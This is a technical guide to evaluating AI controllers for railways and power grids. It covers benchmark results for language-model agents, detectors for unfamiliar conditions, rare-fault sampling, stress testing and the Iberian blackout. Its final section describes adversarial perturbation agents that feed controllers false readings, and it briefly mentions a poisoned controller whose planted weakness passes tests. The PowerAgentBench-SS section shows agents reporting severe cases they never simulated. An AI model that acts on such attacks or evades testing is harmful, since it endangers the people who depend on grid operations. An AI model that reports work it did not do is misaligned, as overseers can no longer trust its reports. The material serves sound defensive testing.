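Tests on a simulated railway station with five platform tracks show how much the choice of test cases matters. *Graph learning-assisted logic-based Benders decomposition for distributionally robust in-station train rescheduling* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser, guided by a neural network, that reschedules trains when a track or a station approach closes for an unknown time. The plain version minimises the expected delay over several possible reopening times, and the "robust" version also allows for errors in the probabilities of those times. Li and colleagues then made the closures half or twice as long as the optimiser's predictions assumed.

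| Actual closure length compared with prediction | Total delay, plain version | Total delay, robust version |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 97.64 train-minutes | 100.92 |
| Same | 132.09 | 127.98 |
| Double | 255.42 | 284.37 |

The robust version was better only when the predictions were right. When closures lasted twice as long as predicted, it caused 11 per cent more delay than the plain version. It protects against wrong probabilities within a set range, and Li and colleagues conclude that this may not compensate for predictions that are systematically too short or too long. Evaluators should ask which errors a product described as "robust" is designed to handle.

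In another experiment, Li and colleagues ran the robust version on the same four timetables with the same average closure length but different random events. The average delay was 60.90 train-minutes, less than half of the 127.98 in the table. The choice of random seeds for the events thus changed the result far more than the choice of version did. Each experiment used only five seeds, which are probably too few to show whether a 3 per cent difference between versions is real.

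After testing each factor alone, testers combine them, because the combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. In the station, closures alone caused 54.46 train-minutes of delay, late arrivals 4.04 and longer stops 3.83. These add up to 62.33, but the simulation with all three gave 45.41, less than with closures alone. One possible reason is that the program uses late arrivals and long stops to estimate how serious a disruption is, so removing them may have made its predictions of the reopening time worse. If so, the test with closures alone created a situation in which the program predicted poorly but which would seldom occur in practice.

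Testing every combination is rarely possible. Six factors with three levels each give 729 combinations, but only 15 pairs of factors. It is more practical to test each pair of factors at their most severe levels and add the larger combinations that are likely according to the hazard analysis, such as a heatwave with high demand, hot lines and failing sensors.

### FLARE

*FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, October 2026) is a benchmark that applies most of this procedure to language-model agents. It simulates a feeder, a line that distributes power to a district, after a fault. Protective equipment has already isolated the damaged section, and the agent has to restore power to the other customers by operating switches that connect them to neighbouring feeders. The agent can request reports, send a crew to inspect a location, simulate a switching action or carry one out, with at most four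 switching operations in an episode.

The main set has 800 cases, which combine measured German load and generation data with simulated faults. Each case appears in five observation settings that change only the available information, not the fault or the best plan.

| Setting | Grid points with measurements | False reports from customer calls | Missed reports from customer calls | Errors of fault indicators | Stated age of measurements |
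|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 min |
| Sparse | 35% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 5 min |
| Noisy | 35% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10 min |
| Stale | 35% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 45 min |
| Conflicting | 25% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30 min |

The score is the normalised regret,

R = (C − C*) / (C⁰ − C*), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

C is the energy that customers go without over four hours in the agent's episode, with more weight for commercial and industrial customers. C* is the same measure for the best plan that a search with full information found, and C⁰ is the measure for doing nothing. If C⁰ is 1,000, C* is 200 and C is 360, the regret is (360 − 200)/(1,000 − 200) = 0.2.

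Subrahmanyam and Choudhary ran five models for 78,750 episodes in total, including additional tests. The main results are:

| Model | Mean regret | 95th percentile | Mean, clean | Mean, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.082 | 0.814 | 0.060 | 0.089 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 24B | 0.088 | 0.969 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.111 | 0.873 | 0.066 | 0.140 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.124 | 1.000 | 0.065 | 0.158 |
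| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.148 | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.172 |

The median regret was zero for every model, so at least half of each model's episodes matched the best known plan. A minority of failures produced the average regret. For the best model, the worst 5 per cent of episodes each had a regret of at least 0.814, and together they account for at least half of its mean. For two models, at least one episode in 20 was no better than doing nothing, and may have been worse, because regret is capped at 1. An evaluator should therefore also ask for the uncapped cost of the worst episodes.

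Poorer observations hurt every model, though by different amounts. Llama's regret more than doubled between the clean and conflicting settings, while the 7B Qwen model's rose by half. The settings change several things at once, so the results do not show which defect caused the increases. The stale setting differs from the noisy one only in the stated age of the measurements, because the simulator changes that label without supplying old readings. A company that worries about delayed data therefore has to replay real delays.

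Three further sets of 200 cases changed which switches are normally open, raised the ratio of local generation to consumption by 50 per cent, and raised the loading of the equipment towards 95 per cent. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary found no consistent effect. The 15 changes in mean regret ranged from −0.023 to +0.017, and every confidence interval included zero. They caution that this does not establish general robustness. The models had not been trained on the ordinary FLARE cases, so the changed cases did not depart from specialised training in the way they would for a controller trained on one grid. Regret also compares the agent with the best plan for the same case, so it can stay flat while outages get worse if a heavily loaded grid leaves more customers without power under any plan.

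A run-time guard checked each proposed connection with a power-flow calculation and rejected 15,706 actions. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary then carried out the rejected actions on a copy of the simulated grid, and 15,142 (96.4 per cent) caused a violation. More than half of the rejected actions involved an overload. The guard kept every unsafe action from taking effect, but the agents themselves made between 0.16 and 0.21 unsafe proposals per episode. The guard also used the true state of the simulated grid, whereas a guard in a control room would depend on incomplete measurements.

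The five models date from 2024 and early 2025 and have 3 to 24 billion parameters. They were small and old by late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Conventional methods are still a useful benchmark. With noisy observations, an idealised version of the usual restoration software had a regret of 0.054 and a simple greedy program 0.060, compared with 0.089 for the best language model. When Subrahmanyam and Choudhary cut the prompt down to a bare description of the permitted commands, the regret of the smallest Qwen model rose by 0.668 and Llama's fell by 0.049. A company that changes the prompt after the tests therefore needs to run them again.

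### Neural networks in place of power-flow calculations

Some AI systems for grids use a neural network to estimate voltages and flows because it is faster than a conventional solver. If these estimates are inaccurate under new conditions, every decision based on them is suspect.

Ghamizi and colleagues trained such networks to find the cheapest way to meet demand under varying loads, then tested them with one line removed or with changed generation prices. On the 9-bus and 30-bus grids, a line outage barely changed how well the answers satisfied the power-flow equations. On the 118-bus grid, the mean squared error in those equations rose from 0.000002 to 0.0138 with an outage and to 2.52 with changed prices, more than a million times the original value. The training data varied only the loads, so it contained no examples of how prices affect the answer.

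The published version of *SafePowerGraph* (Ma, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) extends the tests to five grids with up to 13,659 buses. Price changes remained the hardest condition and raised one of the errors by as much as five orders of magnitude. Training the networks to respect the physical equations reduced violations of those equations up to tenfold during line outages.

Tests on unfamiliar grids support physics-based training less strongly. In *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction*, Okoyomon, Yaniv and Goebel (2025) trained models on nine distribution grids and tested them on a tenth, repeating this until each of the ten had been the test grid. They trained every design five times. Typical errors were 3 to 11 times larger on the unfamiliar grid than on familiar ones. Penalising violations of the power-flow equations during training brought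 no improvement that they could distinguish from chance.

The largest errors were much worse than the typical ones. The design with the most accurate voltages on familiar grids had a median error of 0.0158 per unit on unfamiliar ones, or 1.6 per cent of the nominal voltage. Its largest error on one rural grid, averaged over the five training runs, was 0.6428, or 64 per cent. The errors of two simple linear approximations, which need no training, never exceeded 0.0577. One of them, designed for distribution grids, also beat every neural network on the familiar grids, although it had transformer data that the networks lacked. Suppliers of such neural networks should have to compare them with this kind of baseline and report the largest error alongside the median.

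On a small grid with 15 buses, the same design had a median error of 0.1242, and half of the test cases had errors between 0.1235 and 0.1249. Outputs this consistent can look trustworthy to an operator even when they are all wrong by about 12 per cent.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A detector of unfamiliar inputs warns the operator, or hands over control, when the network leaves its operating envelope or the system meets a situation unlike those in its training. The simplest detectors compare recent data with the training data. Tonguz and Taschin suggest withdrawing their traffic-light controller when D reaches 0.04, the value at which travel time roughly doubles in their artificial hours. With that threshold, the controller would have stayed in use between 9 and 10 am, when D was 0.032 and travel time had already tripled. A threshold on the mix of movements also needs to be combined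 with one on the number of vehicles.

Zhang's detector for distribution grids uses the system's own uncertainty. Several neural networks, or randomly altered copies of one, each predict the range of rewards that may follow an action. If they predict the same wide range, the outcome depends on chance factors such as wind and prices, and more training data would not narrow the range. If their predictions disagree, they were probably trained on too few similar situations. When the disagreement exceeds a threshold, a slower and more conservative optimiser takes over. The results of Okoyomon and colleagues suggest why separately trained networks may help. On the 15-bus grid, each network's errors varied little from case to case, but errors differed widely between the five training runs.

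To measure a detector, testers label every test case as inside or outside the envelope and calculate

miss rate = outside cases without a warning / all outside cases,

false warning rate = inside cases with a warning / all inside cases.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false warnings, so a supplier has to report both rates at the same threshold. Zhang's method starts from the share of misses that the company will tolerate. Even a low false warning rate can burden operators. Suppose a grid is outside its envelope in 1 per cent of 100,000 five-minute steps, which cover almost a year. A detector with a 5 per cent miss rate and a 1 per cent false warning rate gives 950 correct warnings and 990 false ones. If the grid is outside its envelope only 0.1 per cent of the time, the detector gives 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, and operators will soon learn to ignore the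 warnings.

The 2021 grid competition limited warnings because each one takes up some of the operator's attention. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) models that attention as a budget that shrinks with each warning. Without the limit, a controller could avoid every miss by warning all the time.

Counting steps can also make a late detector look useful. A departure from the envelope that lasts three hours covers 36 steps. A detector that reacts half an hour before the end catches six of those steps, but the operator has worked without a warning for two and a half hours. Testers should count whole departures and accept a warning only if it leaves enough time for the handover. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses at most 5 per cent of departures, they need to test it on 59 independent departures without a miss. Few companies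 have that many on record, so most will come from simulation.

The measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of change tested. Testers can, for example, set the threshold using heatwaves and line outages, then measure misses on a kind of change not used to set it, such as new equipment. Inputs that an attacker has crafted to look normal need separate tests. Testers should also record whether the system performed badly in each case. If the system fails inside the envelope and the detector raises no alarm, the envelope is probably too wide.

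The final runs combine the controller, detector and fallback, with their real computing times, because a slow fallback may act too late.

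## Testing rare faults

Testers can simulate a heatwave or a closed platform as often as they like. Combinations of faults are harder to test, because there are too many to try them all and only a few are dangerous. An AI controller that can handle any one outage may still fail when two particular lines go down on the same afternoon, and testers have to find that pair.

### Why random simulation misses them

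The 118-bus grid of the 2026 challenge has 186 lines, which gives 186 single outages, 17,205 pairs and 1,055,240 triples. The N-1 rule covers only the single outages. Suppose ten of the pairs cause a blackout. A tester who picks pairs at random hits one of the ten about once in 1,720 tries and needs about 178,000 tries on average to see every pair, roughly ten times as many as working through the list.

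A simulator that produces outages at their natural rate does far worse, because both lines have to fail within the same few hours. A benchmark's built-in outages may not help either. The challenge's attacker, which can hit only 22 lines and one per region at a time, can produce just 156 of the 17,205 pairs. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, gives the relative variance of plain simulation as

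(1 − p) / (pN),

where p is the probability that a run fails and N is the number of runs. The relative error is the square root of this. If one run in a million fails, a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 100 million runs.

### Enumeration and screening

Testers can often simulate every pair of line failures. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) does this for a model of the European grid that satisfies the N-1 rule, leaving out bridges, the lines whose loss alone would split the grid. After each double failure, the program recalculates the flows and removes any overloaded lines, and repeats this until no overloads remain or the grid splits. If the grid splits, a part counts as blacked out when its frequency would change by more than 1 hertz per second.

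Testing every combination of faults takes longer when an AI controller has to respond to them. If the controller takes half a second per step and each test covers one simulated hour, or 12 steps, testing all pairs of faults takes about 29 hours on one machine, and testing all triples takes 73 days. These times cover a single starting state, and a company will want to test many.

Screening reduces the work by ranking the cases with a quick estimate, so that testers run the full simulation only for the worst. A common estimate for grids, which Krame Kadurha and colleagues also use to choose switching actions, is the line outage distribution factor L. It gives the share of a failed line's power that moves onto another line:

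new flow = old flow + L × flow on the failed line.

If a line with a limit of 100 megawatts carries 80, the failed line carried 60 and L is 0.4, the new flow is 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 104 megawatts. This exceeds the limit, so the case goes on the shortlist. The estimate may rank a dangerous case so low that nobody simulates it. Testers can measure how often this happens on a grid small enough to simulate every case.

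### PowerAgentBench-SS

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) provides such a measurement for language-model agents that carry out fault studies. The test grid has 39 buses and 46 branches (lines and transformers), which gives 1,035 possible double outages. An agent may simulate 80 of them and report 20, ranked by severity. It can also call two quick screens and propose changes in generation. A hidden program simulates all 1,035 cases to score the report. The benchmark repeats the task for eight variants of load and generation.

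Let O be the 20 worst pairs, D the pairs the agent reports and V the pairs it has simulated. The benchmark has three recall measures:

submitted recall = |D ∩ O| / 20,

evidence-backed recall = |D ∩ V ∩ O| / 20,

found recall = |V ∩ O| / 20.

Suppose an agent simulates 12 of the 20 worst pairs but reports only eight of them, along with three others of the 20 that it guessed without simulating. Its submitted recall is 0.55, its evidence-backed recall is 0.40 and its found recall is 0.60. The gap between submitted and evidence-backed recall is due to the guesses, and the gap between found and evidence-backed recall is due to the pairs the agent found but did not report.

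| Method | Pairs simulated | Found recall | Evidence-backed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank pairs by how loaded the lines already are | 80 | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Mixture of three screens | 80 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Outage-factor screen | 80 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Random choice | 80 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Command-R, 35B | 19 | 0.131 | 0.019 |
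| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 28 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The simplest screen did best. The outage-factor screen did no better than chance, possibly because the severity score adds a penalty when the grid splits, and the formula for L fails in that case. Qwen3.5 apparently only simulated the outage-factor screen's top candidates. Command-R found some severe cases but submitted a report in only one of the eight variants. The recall of GPT-5.5, which is no longer a current model, varied widely between variants (standard deviation 0.214). The ranking of methods depends on the goal. The mixture of screens found fewer than a quarter of the 20 worst pairs but, unlike GPT-5.5, it found the worst pair in every variant.

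The false-safe rate is the share of dangerous cases that an agent either omits from its report or includes without having simulated them. Mylonas and colleagues define the rate but don't include it in their results tables. They count the worst 5 per cent of pairs as dangerous, or 52 per variant, but a report can list only 20. Even a perfect agent would omit 32 of the 52, a false-safe rate of 62 per cent. GPT-5.5 simulated and reported six of the 20 worst pairs on average, so its rate must lie between 62 and 88 per cent, depending on how many of the other pairs it reported were dangerous. An agent that reported the right 20 pairs without simulating any would have a rate of 100 per cent.

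A company that uses this measure should allow a report long enough to include every dangerous case and require a list of the cases the agent did not simulate. It should also define "dangerous" by the grid's operating limits, because if a fixed 5 per cent of pairs count as dangerous, even a very secure grid has 52 dangerous pairs.

### Importance sampling

Enumeration shows which combinations are dangerous but not how often the controller will fail. Importance sampling estimates that rate by making a rare fault common in the test and correcting for it afterwards. Each run gets a weight,

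w = p / q,

where p is the probability of its faults on the real network and q is their probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of runs.

Suppose two lines each fail in 1 week in 100, independently of each other, so that both fail in 1 week in 10,000. Testers make the double fault occur in 1 simulated week in 10, which gives each fault week a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. They simulate 1,000 weeks. About 100 contain the double fault, and 20 of those end in failure. The estimate is

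20 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per week.

The relative error is about 1/√20, or 22 per cent. Plain simulation would produce one failure every 50,000 weeks on average, so it would need about a million weeks to reach the same precision.

The estimate covers only failures that involve the double fault. Each of the roughly 900 other weeks has a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, so a single failure among them would add 1.1 × 10⁻³ to the estimate, more than 50 times its current value. If none of the 900 weeks has a failure, testers can conclude only that the failure rate in such weeks is below about 0.3 per cent, by the 3/n rule. They therefore need a separate, much larger set of ordinary weeks.

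The value of p can be wrong too. Suppose the two lines hang on the same towers, and a storm brings both down in 1 week in 1,000. Both then fail in about 11 weeks in 10,000. The correct weight is 0.011, and the failure rate is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ per week, eleven times the estimate. The test results would not reveal this mistake. Testers would still count 20 failures and report an error of 22 per cent, because that figure measures only random sampling error. More runs would reduce the sampling error but would not correct the estimate. The storm may also damage other lines nearby, in which case the controller would fail in more than 20 per cent of the fault weeks. For every combination of faults, testers should identify any single event that could cause them all, such as a storm or a bad software update, and give that event its own probability.

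*Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (2026) shows how to choose the test probabilities q for a grid. The method varies only which line fails and for how long. It uses trial runs to find the faults that lead to the worst overloads, then raises q for those faults. It then fixes the probabilities and starts a fresh set of runs for the estimate. Every fault that is possible on the real network must have a q above zero, because the estimate would otherwise omit that fault without warning.

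### Splitting

Some failures build up in stages, as when one overloaded line after another trips. Splitting takes advantage of these stages by copying the runs that have already come close to failure. López describes the procedure for a wireless network, and it carries over to a grid:

1. Choose levels that lead towards a blackout, for example a line at 95 per cent of its limit, an overload, a first trip, a second trip and the blackout itself.
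2. Start M runs, and stop each one when it reaches the first level or the week ends.
3. Save the complete state of every run that reached the level.
4. Copy saved states at random until there are M runs again, and continue each copy with new random events.
5. Repeat this for each level, and multiply the shares of runs that got through.

If one run in ten gets through at each of the five levels, the probability of a blackout is 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵. López approximates the relative variance as the sum over all levels of

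(1 − pₖ) / (pₖM),

where pₖ is the share that gets through at level k. With M = 1,000, the sum is 0.045 and the relative error is 21 per cent. This takes 5,000 partial runs, while plain simulation would need about 2.2 million full ones. The true error is probably somewhat larger, since the formula ignores the resemblance between copies of the same state.

The saved state has to include the AI controller's own memory. Splitting also helps little when a failure happens in a single step. If a substation fire disconnects eight lines at once, there are no near misses to copy, so importance sampling is the better choice.

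López points out that a lower share at the early levels indicates better robustness, and a lower share at the later levels indicates better recovery or containment. Testers can also restart the saved states under a different controller to compare an AI controller with the present method in the same near-critical situations. A related method, subset simulation, applies the same multiplication to uncertain inputs. In *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, Liu, Wang and Wang (2025) used it on a 9-bus grid to estimate how often a fault makes the grid unstable, and found it more efficient than plain simulation.

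### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers who want to fix a weakness need to see how the failure happens. Adaptive stress testing uses a search program to find the likeliest path to a failure. In the version that Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the program chooses the disturbances in a simulation and learns from a reward:

- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose;
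- at the end, a large bonus if the run failed;
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failing.

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole path's probability. The program therefore learns first to cause a failure and then to cause it with more likely disturbances. On a grid, the miss distance could be the spare capacity on the most heavily loaded line. Suppose a blackout can follow from two independent outages with a probability of 10⁻⁴ each, or from one such outage and a forecast error with a probability of 0.01. The first path scores ln(10⁻⁸) = −18.4 and the second ln(10⁻⁶) = −13.8, so the search settles on the second. The search needs no access to the tested system's internals, because it controls only the seeds of the simulator's random numbers. Testers can replay any failure from its seeds.

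Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the current collision-avoidance system, TCAS. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. They counted a run as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain simulation with the same computing time found none. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to a conflict, and the program then searched for ways to cause one, so these shares are not collision rates.

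In one failure, the two aircraft crossed altitudes during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other. In another, three aircraft all received an instruction to climb because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and, in a second search, 39 on which only TCAS failed. A network company could compare an AI controller with its current method in the same way. It could also compare a retrained controller with the previous version, because the new one can be better on average and still fail in situations that the old one handled.

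A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety, because the program may have missed one. The search also relies on a model to calculate which failures are most likely. The aircraft simulation, for example, left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so some of the sudden manoeuvres it found are even rarer in reality than calculated. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes related methods that calculate the most probable path to a blackout, and explains that importance sampling can use this path to choose which faults to make more common in the simulation.

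### Would a scenario library have held the Iberian blackout?

All these methods search only among faults that the simulator can produce. Many testers therefore also replay past incidents and near misses from a scenario library, with the AI system in control. Such a library can still miss events like the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal. None of the causes that investigators identified for that blackout involved AI.

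In the half hour before the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, operators damped two episodes of oscillation by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that these measures worked but raised voltages. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. These plants had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that supports voltage without delivering energy. Because they absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, the cut raised the voltage further. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), 355 megawatts disconnected near Granada at 12:32:57, followed about 20 seconds later by two further losses of 727 and 928 megawatts. After each disconnection, less reactive power was being absorbed, so the voltage rose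 at the remaining plants. At 12:33:21 the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco opened.

A library of line outages would not have included this sequence, even with all 17,205 pairs or every triple, because high voltage disconnected power plants while the lines were lightly loaded. PowerAgentBench-SS does not model voltage limits, and in the European cascade study lines trip only when they are overloaded. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), concluded that the circumstances of the event far exceeded the N-1 criterion, and Power Peak Digest reports that planners had found no N-1 violations beforehand.

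A library of earlier blackouts would have missed the Iberian blackout too, because ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the first of its kind. Near misses would have come closer, since EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) found that overvoltage protection had frequently disconnected generation and demand in Spain before that day. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review and have an interest in blaming the way the grid was run, just as Red Eléctrica has an interest in calling the event exceptional. But Power Magazine reports that the official investigators found root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. A tester who had replayed such disconnections with more plants and higher voltages might have found the cascade, if the simulator included the plants' protection settings.

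In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) built a library of this kind for a simulated grid with 2,000 buses. Its 74 events include plant trips, drops in output, load disconnections and switching actions. In full simulations with one setting of the plants' protection, 33 of the events caused further plants to trip. A faster screening method flagged all 33, along with 11 harmless events, and correctly classed 25 others as safe. Albustami and Taha already knew how the blackout had happened when they chose the events, so their result shows that a library can include such a blackout, but not that anyone would have included it beforehand.

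Their simulations also show that a library has to store the state of the grid with each event. The same drop in output did not cause a collapse when the renewable plants actively controlled voltage. On four smaller grids, the screening could not declare any event safe when it had only measurements from the transmission side, because 98 per cent of the plants lacked the necessary data.

A controller trained to keep spare capacity on the lines could have made matters worse, because reducing the load on the lines would have raised the voltage. The lines abroad were lost 24 seconds after the first disconnection, so a controller that acts every five minutes could not have responded. A useful test would start half an hour before the disconnections and measure how much voltage margin the controller's decisions leave.

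Companies can repeat this exercise with their own records by building the library from incidents up to a certain date and counting how many later incidents and near misses it contains.

### A railway without power

The blackout also disrupted rail services across much of the peninsula. Random breakdowns in a railway simulator would almost never produce such a day. If each of 80 trains independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down in a given hour, the probability that ten or more break down in the same hour is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. But a power failure stops every electric train in the area at once. As with the two lines on the same towers, the simulator leaves out the common cause, so testers have to write the scenario by hand.

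The scenario should restore power region by region, since power took up to 16 hours to return in some parts of Spain. Testers can then check whether an AI assistant sends trains into sections that still have no power, and whether it clears stranded trains from the junctions that the first services to restart will need. They should also cut some of the assistant's data feeds, because the blackout also disrupted telecommunications.

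## Testing corrupted and hostile inputs, and measuring recovery

A railway assistant loses information when its data feeds fail. A faulty sensor or an attacker can also supply false information, and an AI system that relies on it may choose an action that suits the reported state of the network but not its actual state. Testers therefore give the system false inputs, count the decisions that change, and follow the network until it has recovered or failed. The fullest published method for doing this on a power grid comes from Tjhay and colleagues at INESC TEC, a research institute in Porto.

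### False readings on an unchanged grid

The INESC TEC study tests AI controllers in the Grid2Op simulator. A perturbation agent, a program placed between the simulator and the controller, alters the observation and leaves the simulated grid alone. If o is the true observation, δ the alteration and f the controller's policy, the simulator carries out the action

a = f(o + δ)

on the true grid. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 megawatts carries 70, and the perturbation agent changes the reading to 105. The controller may split a substation to relieve this imaginary overload. The split is real, and the power it diverts can overload another line.

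Leaving the grid unaltered makes the results easy to interpret. Testers can run each episode twice with the same demand and outages, once with true readings and once with altered ones. Any difference in the outcome then comes from the controller's response to false data.

The assumption also excludes several kinds of attack. Someone who opens a circuit breaker changes the grid itself, so the controller receives an accurate report of a damaged network. An attacker can also tamper with the controller's commands without touching its inputs. *Data Poisoning* (2024) draws attention to the training data, which an attacker could alter long before the system enters service. A controller with a weakness planted this way might pass every test that uses altered observations, unless the tester happened to produce the input that triggers the weakness.

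The perturbation agent alters only the AI system's copy of the data. In a control room, a broken meter may send the same false value to both the AI system and the screens of the operators who are supposed to catch the system's mistakes.

### Three perturbation agents

The simplest of the study's perturbation agents imitates sensor faults by altering readings at random. It has no goal, so it tests how the controller handles ordinary equipment faults. A network company should match the type and frequency of these faults to its own maintenance records. If its meters usually fail by repeating their last value, setting readings to zero is a poor test of how the controller would handle their failures.

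The gradient-based agent looks for small input changes that are likely to alter the controller's decision. It finds them using the gradient, which describes how strongly the controller's output responds to a small change in each input. Every altered value stays within 10 per cent of the true one, and a grid's own error checks may miss changes of that size.

The third agent uses reinforcement learning to learn when to interfere. It can leave the data alone for hours and then act when the grid has little spare capacity, which is when a wrong decision does the most harm. It also has more ways to alter the readings, because it can set values to zero or inflate them.

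The learned agent thus differs from the gradient-based one in both the timing and the size of its alterations. If it does more harm, the comparison can't show whether timing or size is responsible. The two may need different remedies, since a plausibility check can catch a reading that suddenly drops to zero but may miss a well-timed change of 8 per cent. Testers could separate the two effects by also testing a learned agent limited to alterations of 10 per cent, and large alterations made at random times.

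An evaluator should ask which readings the perturbation agent could alter, how far and how often, and what it knew about the controller. An agent with access to the policy's internal numbers represents an insider or a thief, while one that sees only inputs and outputs represents an outsider. The evaluator should also ask how long a learned agent trained, because a weak result may only mean that training stopped too early. Instead of building everything themselves, companies can use palaestrAI, a framework maintained by the German research institute OFFIS for training agents on models of critical infrastructure. It stores each experiment, which helps testers repeat a failure.

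### Measuring robustness

The study uses five measures of robustness. In the simplified notation below, R is the reward and T is the number of steps the grid survives in the undisturbed run, and R′ and T′ are the same quantities in the disturbed run.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Reward lost | (ΣR − ΣR′) / ΣR |
| Decisions changed | Steps where f(o + δ) ≠ f(o), divided by all steps |
| Similarity of actions | How much the action chosen with false data has in common with the one chosen with true data |
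| Steps survived | T′, or T′/T as a share |
| Reward per action | ΣR′ / number of actions taken |

To count changed decisions fairly, testers have to compare the controller's actions on correct and corrupted readings of the same grid at the same moment. If they compare actions from two separate runs, one early difference puts the grids into different states, and almost every later decision may differ even if the readings are correct from then on.

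A changed decision may be harmless, as when false data cause a controller to relieve a line by switching a different substation and either action would work. The similarity measure distinguishes slightly different actions from completely different ones. A simple version divides the number of switch settings that both actions change in the same way by the number that either changes. If each action changes four settings and they share three, the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

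Reward per action, which is a controller's total reward divided by the number of actions it takes, helps identify needless activity. If two controllers each earn a reward of 9,000, the one that takes 30 actions scores 300 and the one that takes 90 scores 100. But a controller that acts once, earns 600 and then lets the grid black out would score 600, higher than either. The measure is therefore useful only alongside the number of steps survived.

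### What false inputs did to the controller

Tjhay and colleagues ran their tests on a 14-bus grid with 35 episodes of up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days.

| Perturbation agent | Reward and steps survived | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random sensor faults | Mostly above 90% | 6 to 34 |
| Gradient-based, within 10% | Mostly above 90% | 1.7 |
| Learned | Below 30% | 53 |

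The gradient-based agent changed fewer decisions than random faults did, even though it targeted the controller's weak points. The most likely reason is that its alterations were limited to 10 per cent, whereas a dead sensor can cause a larger error. A company that tested only with small, carefully chosen alterations could therefore conclude that false data hardly affects its controller, and then find that broken meters disturb it 20 times as often.

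The number of changed decisions is also a poor guide to harm. At 34 changes per 1,000 steps, an episode that runs for 90 per cent of its full length contains about 250 changed decisions. At 53 per 1,000, an episode that runs for 30 per cent of its full length contains fewer than 130. The learned agent did far more damage with about half as many changed decisions, presumably because it chose more damaging moments or made larger alterations.

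The study gives no confidence intervals. A fall from above 90 per cent to below 30 is too large to be chance, but smaller differences between settings could be. Thirty-five episodes are also too few for a release decision, because even if all 35 had finished without a blackout, they would support only a claim that at most 8 per cent of such episodes fail. A 14-bus grid also has far fewer meters than a real one, so each false reading could have more influence, or there could be fewer other readings to check it against.

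A controller that withstands one kind of disturbance may fail under another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on groups of cooperating controllers, with tasks that included voltage control on grids and traffic-light control. The experiments applied 13 kinds of disturbance to observations, actions or the environment. Groups that tolerated small random errors in every controller's actions could still fail when one controller received false observations. Controllers that performed better without disturbances also tended to be more robust to mild ones, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. In 9 of the 18 tasks, training settings such as the learning rate mattered more than the choice of learning method, so a supplier that retrains a controller with new settings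 has to repeat these tests even if the method is the same.

### Measuring recovery

For resilience, the INESC TEC method compares the reward curve of the disturbed run with that of the undisturbed run. The area between the curves adds up the loss:

area = Σ (R − R′), from the start of the loss until the curves meet again.

Degradation time runs from the start of the loss to the lowest point, and recovery time runs from the lowest point until the reward is back to normal. Another measure compares the states of the two grids, because the reward can return to normal while lines and substations are still connected differently.

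The following made-up example shows the rewards of three controllers over seven steps. Without a disturbance, each would earn 100 per step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller X | 100 | 70 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Controller Y | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Controller Z | 100 | 70 | blackout | – | – | – | – |

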